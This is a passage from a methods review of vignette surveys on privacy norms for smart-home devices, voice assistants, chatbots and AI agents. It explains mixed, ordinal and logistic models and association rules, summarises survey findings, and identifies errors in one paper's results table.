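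Another problem is that running many tests produces false positives. At the usual threshold of 0.05, a test of a factor with no effect gives a significant result one time in twenty. Apthorpe and colleagues ran 576 tests on the conditions alone, so they could have expected about 29 false positives if no condition had an effect. They used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, lowering it to about 0.00009 (0.05 ÷ 576). Each test was a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares each person's answers to two versions of a flow and checks whether the changes lean in one direction.

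Such a strict threshold leads to few false positives but many missed effects. Suppose 37 people rate a single flow with and without a condition. With an exact version of the test, at least 15 of them would have to change their answer, all in the same direction, for the result to pass the corrected threshold. If only ten people became more accepting and nobody else changed their answer, the result would be non-significant, but it would be poor evidence that the condition doesn't matter.

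### Interactions and predictions for single flows

The mixed model so far assumes that each level adds or subtracts the same amount wherever it appears. An interaction term relaxes this for a chosen pair of levels. If consent raises a doctor's rating from 3.0 to 4.5 but leaves an advertiser's at 1.0, the formula, with the doctor and no consent as baselines, is:

rating = 3.0 − 2.0 × advertiser + 1.5 × consent − 1.5 × (advertiser × consent)

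Each name in the formula is 1 if the vignette contains that level and 0 otherwise. The last term applies only when the advertiser and consent are both present, and here it cancels the benefit of consent. Without this term, the best-fitting model would give consent an effect of 0.75 for both recipients, which is wrong for each. The model would also predict a rating of about 0.6 for the advertiser without consent, which is below the bottom of the scale.

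Interactions are difficult to include because there are so many possible terms. In the chatbot survey, the interaction between seven recipients and eight purposes alone needs 42 extra coefficients. To reduce the risk of false positives, Tran and colleagues included only a few interactions they had predicted, between respondents' general privacy attitudes and either consent or the recipient's location. That is good statistical practice, but it leaves out interactions between details of the flow itself, such as the recipient and the purpose. A recipient whose average effect is near zero might still matter a lot for particular purposes.

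When several people rate the same vignettes, Baguley and colleagues recommend adding an offset for each vignette, just as for each respondent, to check how much the model leaves unexplained. These offsets would be close to zero if the level effects and interactions explained all the differences between vignettes. In their example, students rated the severity of 24 incidents of bullying and harassment. The standard deviation of the vignette offsets was 0.97 before the researchers added any factors and 0.73 after they added three factors and all the two-way interactions. Much of the difference between incidents was therefore due to something in the descriptions that the factors didn't capture.

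That remaining variation is a problem for anyone who wants to judge one particular flow. A survey can estimate the effect of consent very precisely and still mispredict the rating of a flow with consent, because the flow has features of its own. The check is also weaker where it would be most useful. In the chatbot survey, about six in ten of the rated vignettes probably received only one rating, and it is impossible to tell from a single rating how much of its deviation comes from the vignette and how much is error.

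### Ordinal models for five-point scales

Averages and ordinary mixed models treat the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 3 to 4. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) argue that respondents may not see the steps as equal, since "completely unacceptable" and "somewhat unacceptable" could seem closer together than "somewhat unacceptable" and "neutral". They recommend ordinal models, which use only the order of the answers.

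The most common kind, the cumulative model, assumes that each respondent has an underlying degree of acceptance that can take any value. Four thresholds, τ₁ to τ₄, cut this continuum into the five answers. The probability of answer k is:

P(rating = k) = F(τₖ − η) − F(τₖ₋₁ − η)

Here η is the sum of the level effects and the respondent's offset, and F(z) is the probability that a random draw from the assumed distribution, often the normal, falls below z. For the lowest answer the second term is 0, and for the highest the first term is 1. If the thresholds are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 and η is −0.5, the predicted shares of answers 1 to 5 are 16, 34, 34, 14 and 2 per cent.

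This model can avoid mistaking the end of the scale for an interaction. Suppose that consent raises underlying acceptance by exactly one unit, whoever the recipient is:

| Recipient | Mean without consent | Mean with consent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer (η from −0.5 to 0.5) | 2.52 | 3.48 | 0.95 |
| Advertiser (η from −2.5 to −1.5) | 1.18 | 1.68 | 0.50 |

Consent matters equally for the manufacturer and the advertiser, but the advertiser's ratings are bunched at the bottom of the scale, so an analyst who compares the means will conclude that consent matters about twice as much for the manufacturer. This is a practical concern in privacy surveys because respondents reject many of the flows. Liddell and Kruschke, in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, add that an analyst who treats the answers as ordinary numbers cannot reliably detect such errors.

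Still, the ordinary model is not always badly wrong. In the bullying example, Baguley and colleagues estimated thresholds of −5.10, −3.17, −1.06 and 1.24. The gaps between them are 1.93, 2.11 and 2.30, so treating the steps as equal would have been a tolerable approximation, although the researchers could only find that out by fitting the ordinal model.

### Logistic models and association rules

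Abdi and colleagues wanted to know whether a flow would count as a privacy violation, and were less interested in degrees of acceptability. They discarded the neutral answers and sorted the rest into acceptable and unacceptable. The following invented table shows 200 ratings after this step:

| Recipient | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Partner | 40 | 10 |
| Doctor | 30 | 20 |
| Manufacturer | 15 | 35 |
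| Advertiser | 5 | 45 |
| Total | 90 | 110 |

A logistic model predicts the probability p that a rating is "acceptable":

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = intercept + sum of level effects + respondent's offset

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of acceptance. In the table, these odds are 30 to 20, or 1.5, for the doctor and 15 to 35, or 0.43, for the manufacturer. Without the offsets, the coefficient for the manufacturer with the doctor as baseline is ln(0.43 ÷ 1.5), or about −1.25. The effect of a coefficient in percentage points depends on the starting acceptance rate. If consent has a coefficient of 1, it raises acceptance from 50 to 73 per cent for a flow that divides opinion, but only from 5 to about 13 per cent for one that nearly everyone rejects.

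Setting the respondent's offset to zero gives the probability that a person of average strictness accepts the flow, not the share of people who accept it. If that person's probability is 73 per cent and the offsets have a standard deviation of 2, about 65 per cent of the population will accept the flow. As described, Abdi and colleagues' logistic models include age, gender and privacy attitudes but no respondent offset, although each person supplied an average of 168 ratings. The standard errors for personal characteristics such as age are therefore probably much too small.

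Abdi and colleagues also used association rule mining, a technique that searches a data set for rules of the form "if the recipient is an advertiser, the flow is unacceptable". It describes each rule with three numbers:

support = ratings that match both sides of the rule ÷ all ratings

confidence = ratings that match both sides ÷ ratings that match the "if" side

lift = confidence ÷ share of all ratings with that outcome

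For the advertiser rule in the table, support is 45 ÷ 200, or 0.225, and confidence is 45 ÷ 50, or 0.90. Since 55 per cent of all ratings are "unacceptable", lift is 0.90 ÷ 0.55, or 1.64, so respondents choose "unacceptable" 1.64 times as often for advertisers as for recipients in general.

Confidence divided by lift therefore gives the base rate, the share of all ratings with that outcome, which is useful when a publication reports rules but not base rates. In the voice-assistant survey's rules about other people as recipients, the banking rule has a confidence of 0.870 and a lift of 1.409, so about 62 per cent of all ratings for those recipients were "unacceptable". The same calculation gives about 65 per cent for companies and law enforcement. It can also reveal errors. One rule about to-do lists implies a base rate of 49 per cent and has a confidence below the survey's own minimum, so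 its figures are probably misprinted.

The base rate matters because Abdi and colleagues kept only rules with a confidence of at least 0.66, which they compare to a two-thirds majority. When 65 per cent of the ratings are "unacceptable", a detail that makes almost no difference can produce an "unacceptable" rule, whereas an "acceptable" rule requires a detail that nearly doubles the acceptance rate. Unsurprisingly, all six rules for companies and law enforcement have the outcome "unacceptable". Dropping the neutral answers also makes the threshold easier to reach. If 40 people reject a flow, 20 accept it and 40 are neutral, the confidence is 0.67, although only 40 per cent of respondents rejected it.

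The minimum support also limits how specific the rules can be. Abdi and colleagues set it at 0.03, or 3 per cent of the ratings. With ten kinds of people as recipients and 15 data types, any one pairing of the two accounts for only about 0.7 per cent. No rule could therefore combine a recipient with a data type, however strongly respondents felt about the pairing. This is partly why the published rules are general.

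Each method therefore measures something different about a flow such as voice recordings going to the manufacturer with consent. The coefficient for consent measures how much consent raises the rating, but a flow that rises from 1.5 to 2.5 on a five-point scale is still unacceptable to most people. A rule about manufacturers gives the share of rejections across all flows to a manufacturer, including many without consent. To predict how people would rate this particular flow, the tester has to add up all the relevant effects in a model, or use the flow's own ratings if there are enough.

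### An average effect is not a consensus

People may also differ in how much weight they give to a detail. Random slopes allow for this by giving each respondent a personal version of a level's effect:

rating = intercept + (average effect + respondent's deviation) × level + respondent's offset + error

Hox and colleagues describe the offset as a person's threshold for judgement and the slopes as the process by which the person judges. In their second analysis of the income data, they let the effects of three vignette details vary between people. This added nine parameters and reduced the model's deviance, a measure of how badly it fits, by 204. A reduction of about 17 would have been statistically significant. None of the vignette details had a significant average effect in this model, although household size and age did in an earlier model that used the same slopes for everyone. The two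 models also included different variables, so the varying slopes may not be the only reason for the change.

An invented example shows why this matters for norms. A hundred people rate the sharing of their voice recordings with their partner and with the assistant's manufacturer. Sixty of them trust their partner more. The other forty would sooner have a stranger hear the recordings than someone they live with:

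| Group | Partner | Manufacturer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people | 4 | 2 | +2 |
| 40 people | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Everyone | 3.2 | 2.4 | +0.8 |

The average effect of replacing the manufacturer with the partner is +0.8. Its standard error is about 0.15, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 1.1 and the effect is highly significant, but 40 per cent of respondents hold the opposite view. Surveying ten times as many people would shrink the standard error to about 0.05, but the minority would still be 40 per cent. Significance shows that the average differs from zero, but it is a poor guide to how many people share the view.

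The average can even favour the option that most respondents rate lower. If the sixty rated their partner one point above the manufacturer and the forty rated the manufacturer two points above their partner, the average effect would be −0.2. With a thousand respondents divided in the same proportions, that would be a statistically significant result in favour of the manufacturer.

Political scientists have argued about this problem in conjoint experiments, which are similar to vignette surveys but typically ask people to choose between invented candidates whose attributes vary at random. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, show that the average effect of an attribute can indicate the opposite of the true preference, even when every respondent is rational, and that researchers are wrong to read it as the preference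 of a majority. *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Elections* defends the average effect because it measures how an attribute changes a candidate's expected share of the vote. That is a good defence for elections, where vote shares decide the outcome, but acceptability ratings have no equivalent of a vote share. The average is useful to a company deciding which safeguard would improve ratings most, but a privacy norm is supposed to be a shared expectation, so the size of the minority who disagree also matters.

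Random slopes give only a rough estimate of that minority, because the model normally assumes that people's effects follow a bell curve. In the first example, the personal differences have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of about 1.5. A bell curve with those values would put 29 per cent of people on the opposing side, rather than the actual 40. The researcher can get a better estimate by plotting each person's difference, provided that everyone rated both flows. Ideally, each person rates each flow more than once, so that a careless answer is not mistaken for a dissenting view.

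## What surveys of smart-home devices and voice assistants found

Most of the flows in the smart-home survey by Apthorpe and colleagues scored below neutral. The team recruited 2,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and paid each a dollar. They dropped the 269 who missed an instruction to select a particular answer, which left 1,731 American adults. Each person first rated every recipient with no condition attached, then rated each recipient in turn under a list of conditions, for about 80 flows in all.

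The recipient and the condition affected scores much more than the device and the data type did. On the scale from −2 to 2, average scores ranged from −1.53 to 1.38 for pairs of recipient and condition, and from −0.87 to −0.23 for pairs of device and data type. The layout may have contributed to this difference, because respondents could compare recipients and conditions directly but saw only one device and one type of data.

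### Consent and other conditions

For five of the conditions, the table lists the recipients with the lowest and highest averages. Each average covers all the devices and data types for one recipient.

| Condition | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|
| The owner has given consent | 0.58 | 1.38 |
| In an emergency | −0.33 | 0.86 |
| The owner is notified | −0.82 | 0.40 |
| The information is stored indefinitely | −1.53 | −0.87 |
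| The information is used for advertising | −1.51 | −1.24 |

Consent was the only condition with a positive average score for every recipient, from 0.58 for government intelligence agencies to 1.38 for the owner's immediate family. The average for emergencies was positive for every recipient except the intelligence agencies. Only advertising and indefinite storage scored lower than stating no condition.

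This supports asking users' permission less strongly than it seems to, because respondents were judging a flow to which the owner had already agreed, and few people would object to that. Real devices often obtain weaker agreement. One respondent remarked that a customer can consent by accepting a privacy policy without reading it. Flows with the condition "if its privacy policy permits it" averaged below neutral for nearly every recipient. A tester who labels a flow acceptable because the user once clicked "agree" would therefore be using ratings for the wrong condition.

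Permission also matters when the data stay among people who know each other. In *Contextualizing Interpersonal Data Sharing in Smart Homes*, He, Reitinger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,992 American owners of smart devices. Each respondent imagined sharing one type of data with one kind of person, such as a smart TV's viewing history with a babysitter, and said how comfortable they would be. The survey covered 11 kinds of recipient and 18 types of data from six devices. Respondents were then asked whether various conditions would change their answer.

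Of the people who were uncomfortable at first, 51 per cent became at least somewhat comfortable if the recipient had their explicit approval. Of those who were comfortable, 47 per cent became uncomfortable if the recipient could see the data without their explicit approval. A legal duty not to disclose the data made 22 per cent of the uncomfortable respondents comfortable, and a verbal promise did so for 5.5 per cent. Some people change their answers when asked twice, but the weak response to verbal promises suggests that this explains little of the effect of approval. Among respondents who were comfortable sharing data with their spouse, 51 per cent objected to the spouse passing it on.

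### Who receives the data

Apthorpe and colleagues found that ratings differed between recipients inside and outside the home. Other devices in the home were the only recipient with a positive average rating when no condition applied. Ratings for intelligence agencies, internet providers and social media accounts differed significantly from those for the owner's family in at least 98 per cent of comparisons, compared with 12 per cent for other devices in the home.

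Abdi and colleagues examined both sides of this divide in more detail. Their recipients included ten kinds of people and five kinds of organisation: the assistant's provider, advertisers, law enforcement and two types of add-on developer. They fitted separate logistic models to the ratings for people and for organisations. In both models, the recipient improved the fit most, followed by the data type for people and the condition for organisations. Age and general concern about data collection had smaller effects. The half of the respondents who used a voice assistant answered much like the rest.

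Their ranking of people is close to the one He and colleagues obtained. The table shows odds ratios, meaning the odds of a positive answer for each recipient divided by the odds for a neighbour. Abdi and colleagues used visitors as their baseline, so the first column comes from subtracting their coefficient for neighbours from the others and converting the results to odds ratios.

| Recipient | Abdi and colleagues: acceptable | He and colleagues: comfortable |
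|---|---|---|
| Partner or spouse | 24.4 | 27.1 |
| Children | 9.7 | 12.2 |
| Housemates | 5.6 | 10.8 |
| Housekeeper (first survey), babysitter (second) | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Visitors or guests | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| Neighbours | 1 | 1 |

The sizes are similar partly by luck, because the surveys covered different data and asked different questions. The similar order is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how either team scaled its answers.

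He and colleagues write that respondents were over ten times more comfortable sharing with roommates than with neighbours, but that figure compares odds, not shares of people. Their model implies that about 8 per cent of respondents would be comfortable sharing security-camera video, the most sensitive data, with a neighbour. The share rises to 47 per cent for a roommate and 69 per cent for a spouse, the most trusted recipient.

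He and colleagues divide the recipients into long-term residents, domestic workers and incidental users such as landlords, and suggest that respondents' comfort with sharing data rises with the length of the recipient's stay. The recipient's need for the data may explain some of the gaps equally well. Respondents were more comfortable sharing data with a handyperson hired to do a job than with a landlord, an insurer or the police, and their comfort with those three did not differ significantly from their comfort with neighbours. Of those who were comfortable with the handyperson, 72 per cent were no longer comfortable if the access had no time limit.

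### Whether the recipient needs the data

Abdi and colleagues distinguished add-on programs, or skills, that need a given type of data from those that do not. For example, a user's email is relevant to an email-reading skill but not to a music skill. The odds that respondents accepted a flow were about five times higher when the skill was relevant. With neutral answers excluded, respondents rejected 80 per cent of flows to irrelevant skills, close to the 86 per cent for advertisers. Contextual integrity would predict this, since both kinds of skill come from outside companies but only the relevant skill needs the information for its role.

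A weakness of this comparison is that the scenarios gave different organisations different purposes. A ride-hailing service received the home address so that the driver knew where to go, while the police received camera data to investigate a crime. Respondents may therefore have preferred relevant skills partly because they approved of the purpose. Some of the effect estimated for recipient organisations may also be due to their purposes.

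Frik, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Who Cares?*, varied recipient and purpose separately. Their 761 American respondents judged the sharing of data about bystanders, people whom someone else's smart device records, such as an overnight guest or a domestic worker. Each respondent read one overall situation involving a smart camera, speaker or door lock, and then rated a series of flows that differed in recipient, purpose and data format. Frik and colleagues left out combinations that made no sense, such as sending data to a government entity to improve the device, and collected 33,674 ratings. An ordinal mixed model gave these odds ratios, where a value below 1 means that respondents found the flow less acceptable than the baseline:

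| Detail | Baseline | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Employees of the device's maker | The device's owner | 0.41 |
| A government entity | The device's owner | 0.41 |
| Employees of another company | The device's owner | 0.23 |
| The owner's friends, family or neighbours | The device's owner | 0.18 |
| Investigating a crime | Keeping people in the home safe | 1.77 |
| Fixing or improving the device | Keeping people in the home safe | 0.50 |
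| Enforcing house rules | Keeping people in the home safe | 0.32 |
| Sharing a memory | Keeping people in the home safe | 0.25 |
| Recommending products or services | Keeping people in the home safe | 0.21 |
| Monitoring work | Keeping people in the home safe | 0.18 |

Purpose and recipient thus have effects of similar size when the design separates them. The owner's friends and family are less acceptable recipients than the government in this survey, although family is among the most acceptable recipients in the others. The results differ because here the recipients are the owner's relatives, but the data is about somebody other than the owner.

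Respondents rated some combinations of factors differently from what the separate effects suggest. They usually disapproved of sharing data with the government, but on average they accepted it for investigating a crime. Many also made an exception for company employees who were fixing the device. A rule that classifies sharing with the government as unacceptable would match the average rating but misclassify sharing for criminal investigations.

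People's comfort also depends on the kind of data, even when the same device collects it. On a scale from −2 to 2, He and colleagues found average comfort of −0.92 for video, −0.72 for audio, 0.10 for usage history and 0.65 for utility use, such as electricity and heating. Comfort with a security camera's usage history, which shows when something triggered the camera but contains no pictures, was close to neutral at −0.03. Frik and colleagues likewise found that logs were somewhat more acceptable than audio, with odds 19 per cent higher, but they found no significant difference between audio and video.

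The surveys agree less about how much the device itself matters. He and colleagues conclude that it matters less than the type of data, because people gave similar answers about audio from a television, a camera and a voice assistant. However, people were happier to share usage history from a thermostat than from a door lock. The survey had only about 110 respondents for each pairing of device and data, so it could easily have missed smaller differences. In the bystander survey, which collected far more ratings, the odds of a more accepting answer were 43 per cent lower for smart speakers than for cameras.

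### Owners and bystanders

Frik and colleagues asked some respondents to imagine that they owned the device and others that they were bystanders. The situation was a shared rental, an Airbnb stay, a night at a friend's house or domestic work. Neither the role nor the situation had a significant effect on its own. The researchers interpret this as suggesting that owners and bystanders hold fairly similar norms, although earlier studies had found larger differences.

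That conclusion is plausible but not secure. Each respondent played only one role, so comparing roles means comparing different people, which has less statistical power than the comparisons of recipients. The two groups did disagree in the closing questions, where 44 per cent of those playing the owner thought it acceptable for an owner to share a bystander's data, compared with 25 per cent of those playing the bystander. Owners were also more willing to keep the data for a month (64 per cent against 53) and more likely to think bystanders needed no privacy controls (12 per cent against 6). These questions did not specify a recipient and a purpose, so the two groups may have imagined different data flows. They may also have agreed about many specific cases while disagreeing about who should have the final say.

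Bystanders were sometimes the more accepting group. Participants who imagined spending a night at a friend's house accepted the use of smart-lock data to enforce house rules, but those who imagined being the host did not. Frik and colleagues suggest that guests may feel obliged to accept such uses because they depend on their host. If so, a high rating from someone in a weak position may partly reflect deference, and a label based on that rating would record the deference as approval.

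### How well the details predict a rating

A factor can have a large effect on ratings without making them easy to predict. The two logistic models that Abdi and colleagues fitted classified 72.9 per cent of the ratings correctly for people and 73.2 per cent for organisations. The base rates implied by their mined rules show what a constant answer of "unacceptable" would have scored:

| Recipients | Always "unacceptable" | Model with recipient only | Full model |
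|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62% | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Organisations | 65% | 65.9% | 73.2% |

If the rules and the models use the same ratings, the full models beat the constant answer by about 11 and 8 percentage points. For organisations, knowing the recipient adds less than one point, even though the recipient improves the model's fit more than anything else. This is because "unacceptable" was already the best guess for most organisations. Learning that the recipient is an advertiser makes that guess more certain but doesn't change it.

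Abdi and colleagues report the first model's accuracy as 72.9 per cent "with an almost equal split between classes". This may mean that the model was about equally accurate for acceptable and unacceptable ratings. It could also mean that the two ratings were about equally common, but that would conflict with the 38 to 62 split that their rules imply. A reader who assumes the ratings were equally common will compare 72.9 per cent with 50 instead of 62, and think the model about twice as informative as it is.

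The models could have low accuracy even if norms exist. They tried to predict individual people's answers, and when people disagree about a flow, no description of the flow can predict all their ratings. The models also assumed that each detail has the same effect in every combination, which the bystander survey gives reason to doubt. Abdi and colleagues concluded that their models were not accurate enough to decide whether a particular flow should be allowed, so they turned to association rules to look for norms that hold across many scenarios and could serve as default settings.

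Most of the rules classify flows as "unacceptable". Partners were the only recipients with an "acceptable" rule, and respondents still rejected 29 per cent of the flows it covered. For visitors, neighbours, banking details and email, between 86 and 88 per cent of the ratings were "unacceptable". Flows to close friends fell under an "unacceptable" rule only when the scenario gave no purpose. In the logistic model, flows to housekeepers were much more acceptable than flows to neighbours, but respondents still rejected 72 per cent of the flows to housekeepers.

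The rules can also contradict each other. If a voice assistant shares its user's sleeping hours with her partner, the flow is acceptable under the rule for partners but unacceptable under the rule for sleeping hours. Respondents accepted 71 per cent of flows to partners and rejected 75 per cent of flows of sleeping hours. They also rated this flow directly, and those ratings would make a better label than either rule.

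### Assistants built on language models

Manufacturers have begun to build home assistants, such as Amazon's Alexa+, on large language models. These assistants could join a conversation unprompted, so it matters what they say aloud when other people are in the room. In *Alexa, Do Not Say That in Front of my Boss!*, Warin, Tang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 944 smart-speaker owners in Germany and Singapore. Respondents first named their partner, a friend, a coworker and their boss, and answered questions about how close they were to each. They then read scenarios involving these people and chose between three replies that revealed different amounts of information. For example, when the user has asked the speaker to transfer the children's allowance, it can confirm the transfer, add the amount, or give the account numbers as well.

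The odds that respondents chose a more detailed reply were 17 per cent lower when the listener was a coworker rather than a partner, and 30 per cent lower when the listener was a boss, even after the researchers controlled for closeness. With the same control, friends did not differ significantly from partners. Warin and colleagues infer that people treat a friend according to how close they are, but keep a professional distance even from a boss they like. The earlier surveys could not make this distinction because they asked about "a friend" or "a neighbour" in general.

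The topic had a larger effect. The odds of choosing a more detailed reply were 85 per cent lower for money than for bus times. The odds were also 59 per cent lower in scenarios where the assistant exposes a lie. In one, the user turns down a restaurant invitation by claiming to have other plans, and the assistant points out that the evening is free. None of the five parameters of contextual integrity obviously covers the user's wish to keep up an excuse, so Warin and colleagues treat it as part of the purpose of the interaction.

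They conclude that the situation predicts people's choices better than personal traits do. They compare models using the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises complexity and on which lower scores are better. Models based on age, gender, general privacy concern and similar traits score around 39,400 to 39,800, and the final model, which adds the situation, scores 26,737. Part of this drop occurs because the final model leaves out the scenarios in which the user is alone, and using fewer answers lowers the score regardless of how well the model fits. A model of the situation that includes those scenarios scores 36,388, so the conclusion still holds, but by a smaller margin.

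The survey offers only indirect evidence about assistants built on language models. The respondents owned smart speakers, but their answers did not describe experience with a device that interrupts them. German respondents also found the scenarios about lying less plausible than the others. All respondents chose between replies instead of rating how acceptable each was, so the most popular reply could still be one that many people would find too revealing.

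### What replicates and what differs

The divide between inside and outside the home has appeared in China as well as the United States. *Privacy across the boundary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 412 Chinese users of home assistants and interviewed 40 of them. Perceived risk rose sharply when data left the home network, and again when it passed from the service provider to third parties. The pattern held across types of data and groups of users. People accept many risks that seem worthwhile, so perceived risk is not the same as unacceptability. Still, it is reassuring that a different question in a different country produced a similar boundary.

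Results for anonymity are less consistent. In the smart-home survey by Apthorpe and colleagues, anonymity made a significant difference in fewer than 10 per cent of comparisons, though their strict threshold would have missed modest effects. Zhang and colleagues also found that it did little to reduce perceived risk, especially when third parties received the data, and their interviewees doubted that companies would really anonymise it. But in the voice-assistant survey, anonymity reassured people more than any other condition except being able to review or delete the data. Its apparent benefit over having no condition is suspect, however, because scenarios that gave a purpose but no condition scored oddly low, even lower than those that gave neither.

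The surveys also disagree about whether notice affects ratings. Notifying the owner changed ratings significantly in at least 85 per cent of the comparisons that Apthorpe and colleagues made. Frik and colleagues found no significant effect of whether the owner had told the bystander about the device and explained what it did with the data. The two studies tested different kinds of notice and presented them differently. Apthorpe's respondents saw notification in a list with other conditions, which drew attention to it. Frik's respondents read about disclosure once, at the start, and never saw the alternative. When asked what controls bystanders should have, 21 per cent of Frik's respondents mentioned disclosure, more than any other measure. Apparently they wanted to know about the device, but knowing did not make them more willing to have the data shared.

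These differences are hard to resolve because no two surveys covered the same set of flows. Frik and colleagues warn that the levels often differ in meaning as well as wording, so researchers cannot compare effect sizes directly. They propose a meta-analysis that would first match the levels used in different smart-home studies. The surveys also did not repeat questions, so nobody can tell from them whether norms have shifted since 2018. Apthorpe and colleagues found that owners of smart devices were slightly more accepting than other people, by at most 0.17 points for any condition, possibly because familiarity changes people's views or because people who are more relaxed about privacy buy the devices.

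People in different countries seem to agree more on how to rank recipients than on how much detail they will tolerate. In Warin and colleagues' survey, respondents in both Germany and Singapore chose the most revealing replies with a partner, followed by a friend, a coworker and a boss. But in scenarios about money, about 60 per cent of the Germans chose the least revealing reply, compared with about 40 per cent of the Singaporeans. Labelling that reply as correct would therefore match the choices of most Germans but not most Singaporeans. General attitudes would not have predicted this difference, because the Singaporeans reported slightly more concern about privacy. Despres, Ayala Constantino and colleagues (2024), in *My Best Friend's Husband Sees and Knows Everything*, found a similar mismatch in a survey of 1,459 people in four countries that did not use vignettes. Participants in Mexico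 were more likely than the others to be comfortable with smart-home devices, but also more likely to take precautions around them.

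## What surveys of chatbots and AI agents found

In the home surveys, ratings depended heavily on who received the data. Tran and colleagues expected something similar for chatbots but detected no effect of the recipient. Their 300 respondents, all American ChatGPT users, read short paragraphs in which their conversations had gone to a hospital, an insurer, a big technology company or one of four other recipients. Each person rated 30 of these for appropriateness and concern on 100-point scales, where 50 was neutral. The averages were 37.6 for appropriateness and 67.3 for concern.

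### Chatbot conversations

Only the factors that describe safeguards had detectable effects. The table gives the change in each rating, in points.

| Detail | Compared with | Appropriateness | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not informed of the collection | Asked for consent in advance | −4.15 | +2.42 |
| Informed of the collection | Asked for consent in advance | −0.37 (not significant) | +0.23 (not significant) |
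| Identifying details left in | Identifying details removed | −2.03 | +2.33 |
| Not anonymised | Anonymised | −1.36 | +1.12 (not significant) |

The largest effect, 4.15 points, is about an eighth of the standard deviation of the ratings. For conversations that go to an American hospital to improve users' experience with AI, the model predicts an appropriateness of 41 with every safeguard in place and about 34 with none. Even the most favourable estimates for every factor add up to about 46, so a tester who used these predictions as labels, with a cutoff at the neutral point, would mark all 10,080 possible vignettes as inappropriate.

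The model compares every recipient with the hospital, and its confidence intervals exclude differences of more than about 3.5 points, so a lack of data does not fully explain the missing effect of the recipient. The big technology company differed most from the hospital, scoring 1.28 points higher, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.8 to 3.4. In the smart-home survey by Apthorpe and colleagues, by contrast, the averages for pairs of recipient and condition covered nearly three quarters of the scale. Purpose made as little difference as the recipient, with respondents rating sharing for personalised advertising much like sharing for research into the risks of AI. These results are averages over all the other details, so a recipient could still matter for some purposes if the effects cancel out.

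Consent also mattered far less than it did in the smart-home vignettes. One reason may be that those vignettes described an owner who had given consent, whereas these described a user who was "asked for consent" without specifying whether the user agreed. Tran and colleagues conclude that being asked in advance was among what mattered most to respondents. Their estimates support a slightly different conclusion, that respondents minded not knowing, since they rated being asked and merely being informed almost the same.

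Respondents' general attitudes affected the ratings more than any detail of the vignettes. In additional models reported by Tran and colleagues, respondents who were one standard deviation more worried about companies collecting too much information gave appropriateness ratings 6 or 7 points lower. Martin and Nissenbaum found the opposite in 2016, when the details of an information flow mattered more than general attitudes.

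Tran and colleagues suggest that people may object to any sharing of chatbot data, regardless of who receives it or why. Their respondents tended to doubt that their conversations would stay private. Alternatively, the vignettes may not draw the distinctions that matter to users. The researchers also propose that people judge an unfamiliar technology by rules they already know, such as consent. They acknowledge that their cautious analysis may have missed real effects of content and location.

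The first explanation fits the low averages but not the wide spread. With a mean of 37.6 and a standard deviation of 31.3, many ratings must have been above neutral, so respondents did not reject everything. The explanation based on familiar rules doesn't account for why the rules had such small effects. Respondents who skimmed the long, repetitive paragraphs would have produced much the same results, so skimming could also explain the missing effects.

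### Errors in the chatbot results

The table of results in the preprint has mistakes that Tran and colleagues did not correct in the version published in October 2025 at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society. The appropriateness figures for China and the European Union are identical, in all four columns, to those for the big technology company and the university computer scientist, probably because somebody copied them from the wrong rows. The standard errors, 1.07 and 1.15, also suggest a copying error, because location has only three levels and should have smaller ones, as it does in the model of concern (0.70 and 0.73).

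The published table therefore gives no usable estimate of how location affects appropriateness. The text reports that location had no significant effect, and the figures for concern are consistent with that. The data are public, so anyone who needs the missing numbers can refit the model.

Two other entries are inconsistent. For users who were informed but not asked, the t value should be the estimate divided by its standard error, −0.37 / 0.71, or about −0.5, but the table gives −5.42. The printed p value of 0.60 matches −0.5, so the effect is still not significant.

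The error for anonymity matters more. The table gives a p value below 0.001, but the t value of −2.36 corresponds to a p value of about 0.02. With 23 estimates in the model, about one would pass the 0.05 threshold by chance even if no factor had any effect, so the evidence that anonymity makes sharing more appropriate is weak. The evidence on removing identifying details is much stronger. The text omits this factor from its list of significant effects on appropriateness, although the table and the abstract include it.

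### Messages that an agent sends for its user

The chatbot vignettes describe an existing log that reaches someone else. An AI agent can also write and send messages, so it has to decide how much to disclose. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *It's My Agent, Not Me*, asked 169 Americans how much it should disclose. They took 60 scenarios from PrivacyLens, a collection for testing whether language models respect privacy norms. In every scenario, someone breaks a privacy norm by sharing information.

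For each scenario, a language model wrote nine versions of the message, combining three levels of detail with three levels of identifiability. In one scenario, a person tells a mutual friend about a partner-violence survivor's new routine. The vaguest version mentions only that a friend is settling into healthier habits. The most revealing one gives her name, the park where she jogs each morning, and the place where she attends meetings. Respondents answered yes or no to each version, and Guo and colleagues call the pattern of nine answers a privacy boundary. Most respondents did this for ten scenarios.

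The researchers randomly assigned each respondent a role (the sender, recipient or subject of the information) and a kind of sender. Some senders wrote to the recipient themselves, while for others an AI assistant sent the message automatically.

In 72 per cent of cases, respondents accepted some versions and rejected others. *CIDER* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) released the same answers as a data set for testing language models. Acceptance averaged 50 per cent, ranging from 74 per cent for the vaguest anonymous version to 29 per cent for the most detailed one with a name. A tester who labelled all these scenarios "inappropriate" because they break a norm would contradict about half of the answers.

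Guo and colleagues found no significant overall difference between messages from people and messages from AI assistants. What changed was the effect of identifying details. The coefficients of their models imply the following odds ratios for respondents in the sender's role, comparing a fully identifiable message with an anonymous one:

| Whose information it is | The sender writes | The AI assistant sends |
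|---|---|---|
| The sender's own | 1.19 (not significant) | 0.29 |
| Someone else's | 0.11 | 0.05 |

People did not mind including their name when they shared their news themselves, but when an assistant shared it for them, the odds that they accepted a message were about 70 per cent lower if it named them than if it was anonymous. Delegation had no such effect on whether they accepted more detailed messages.

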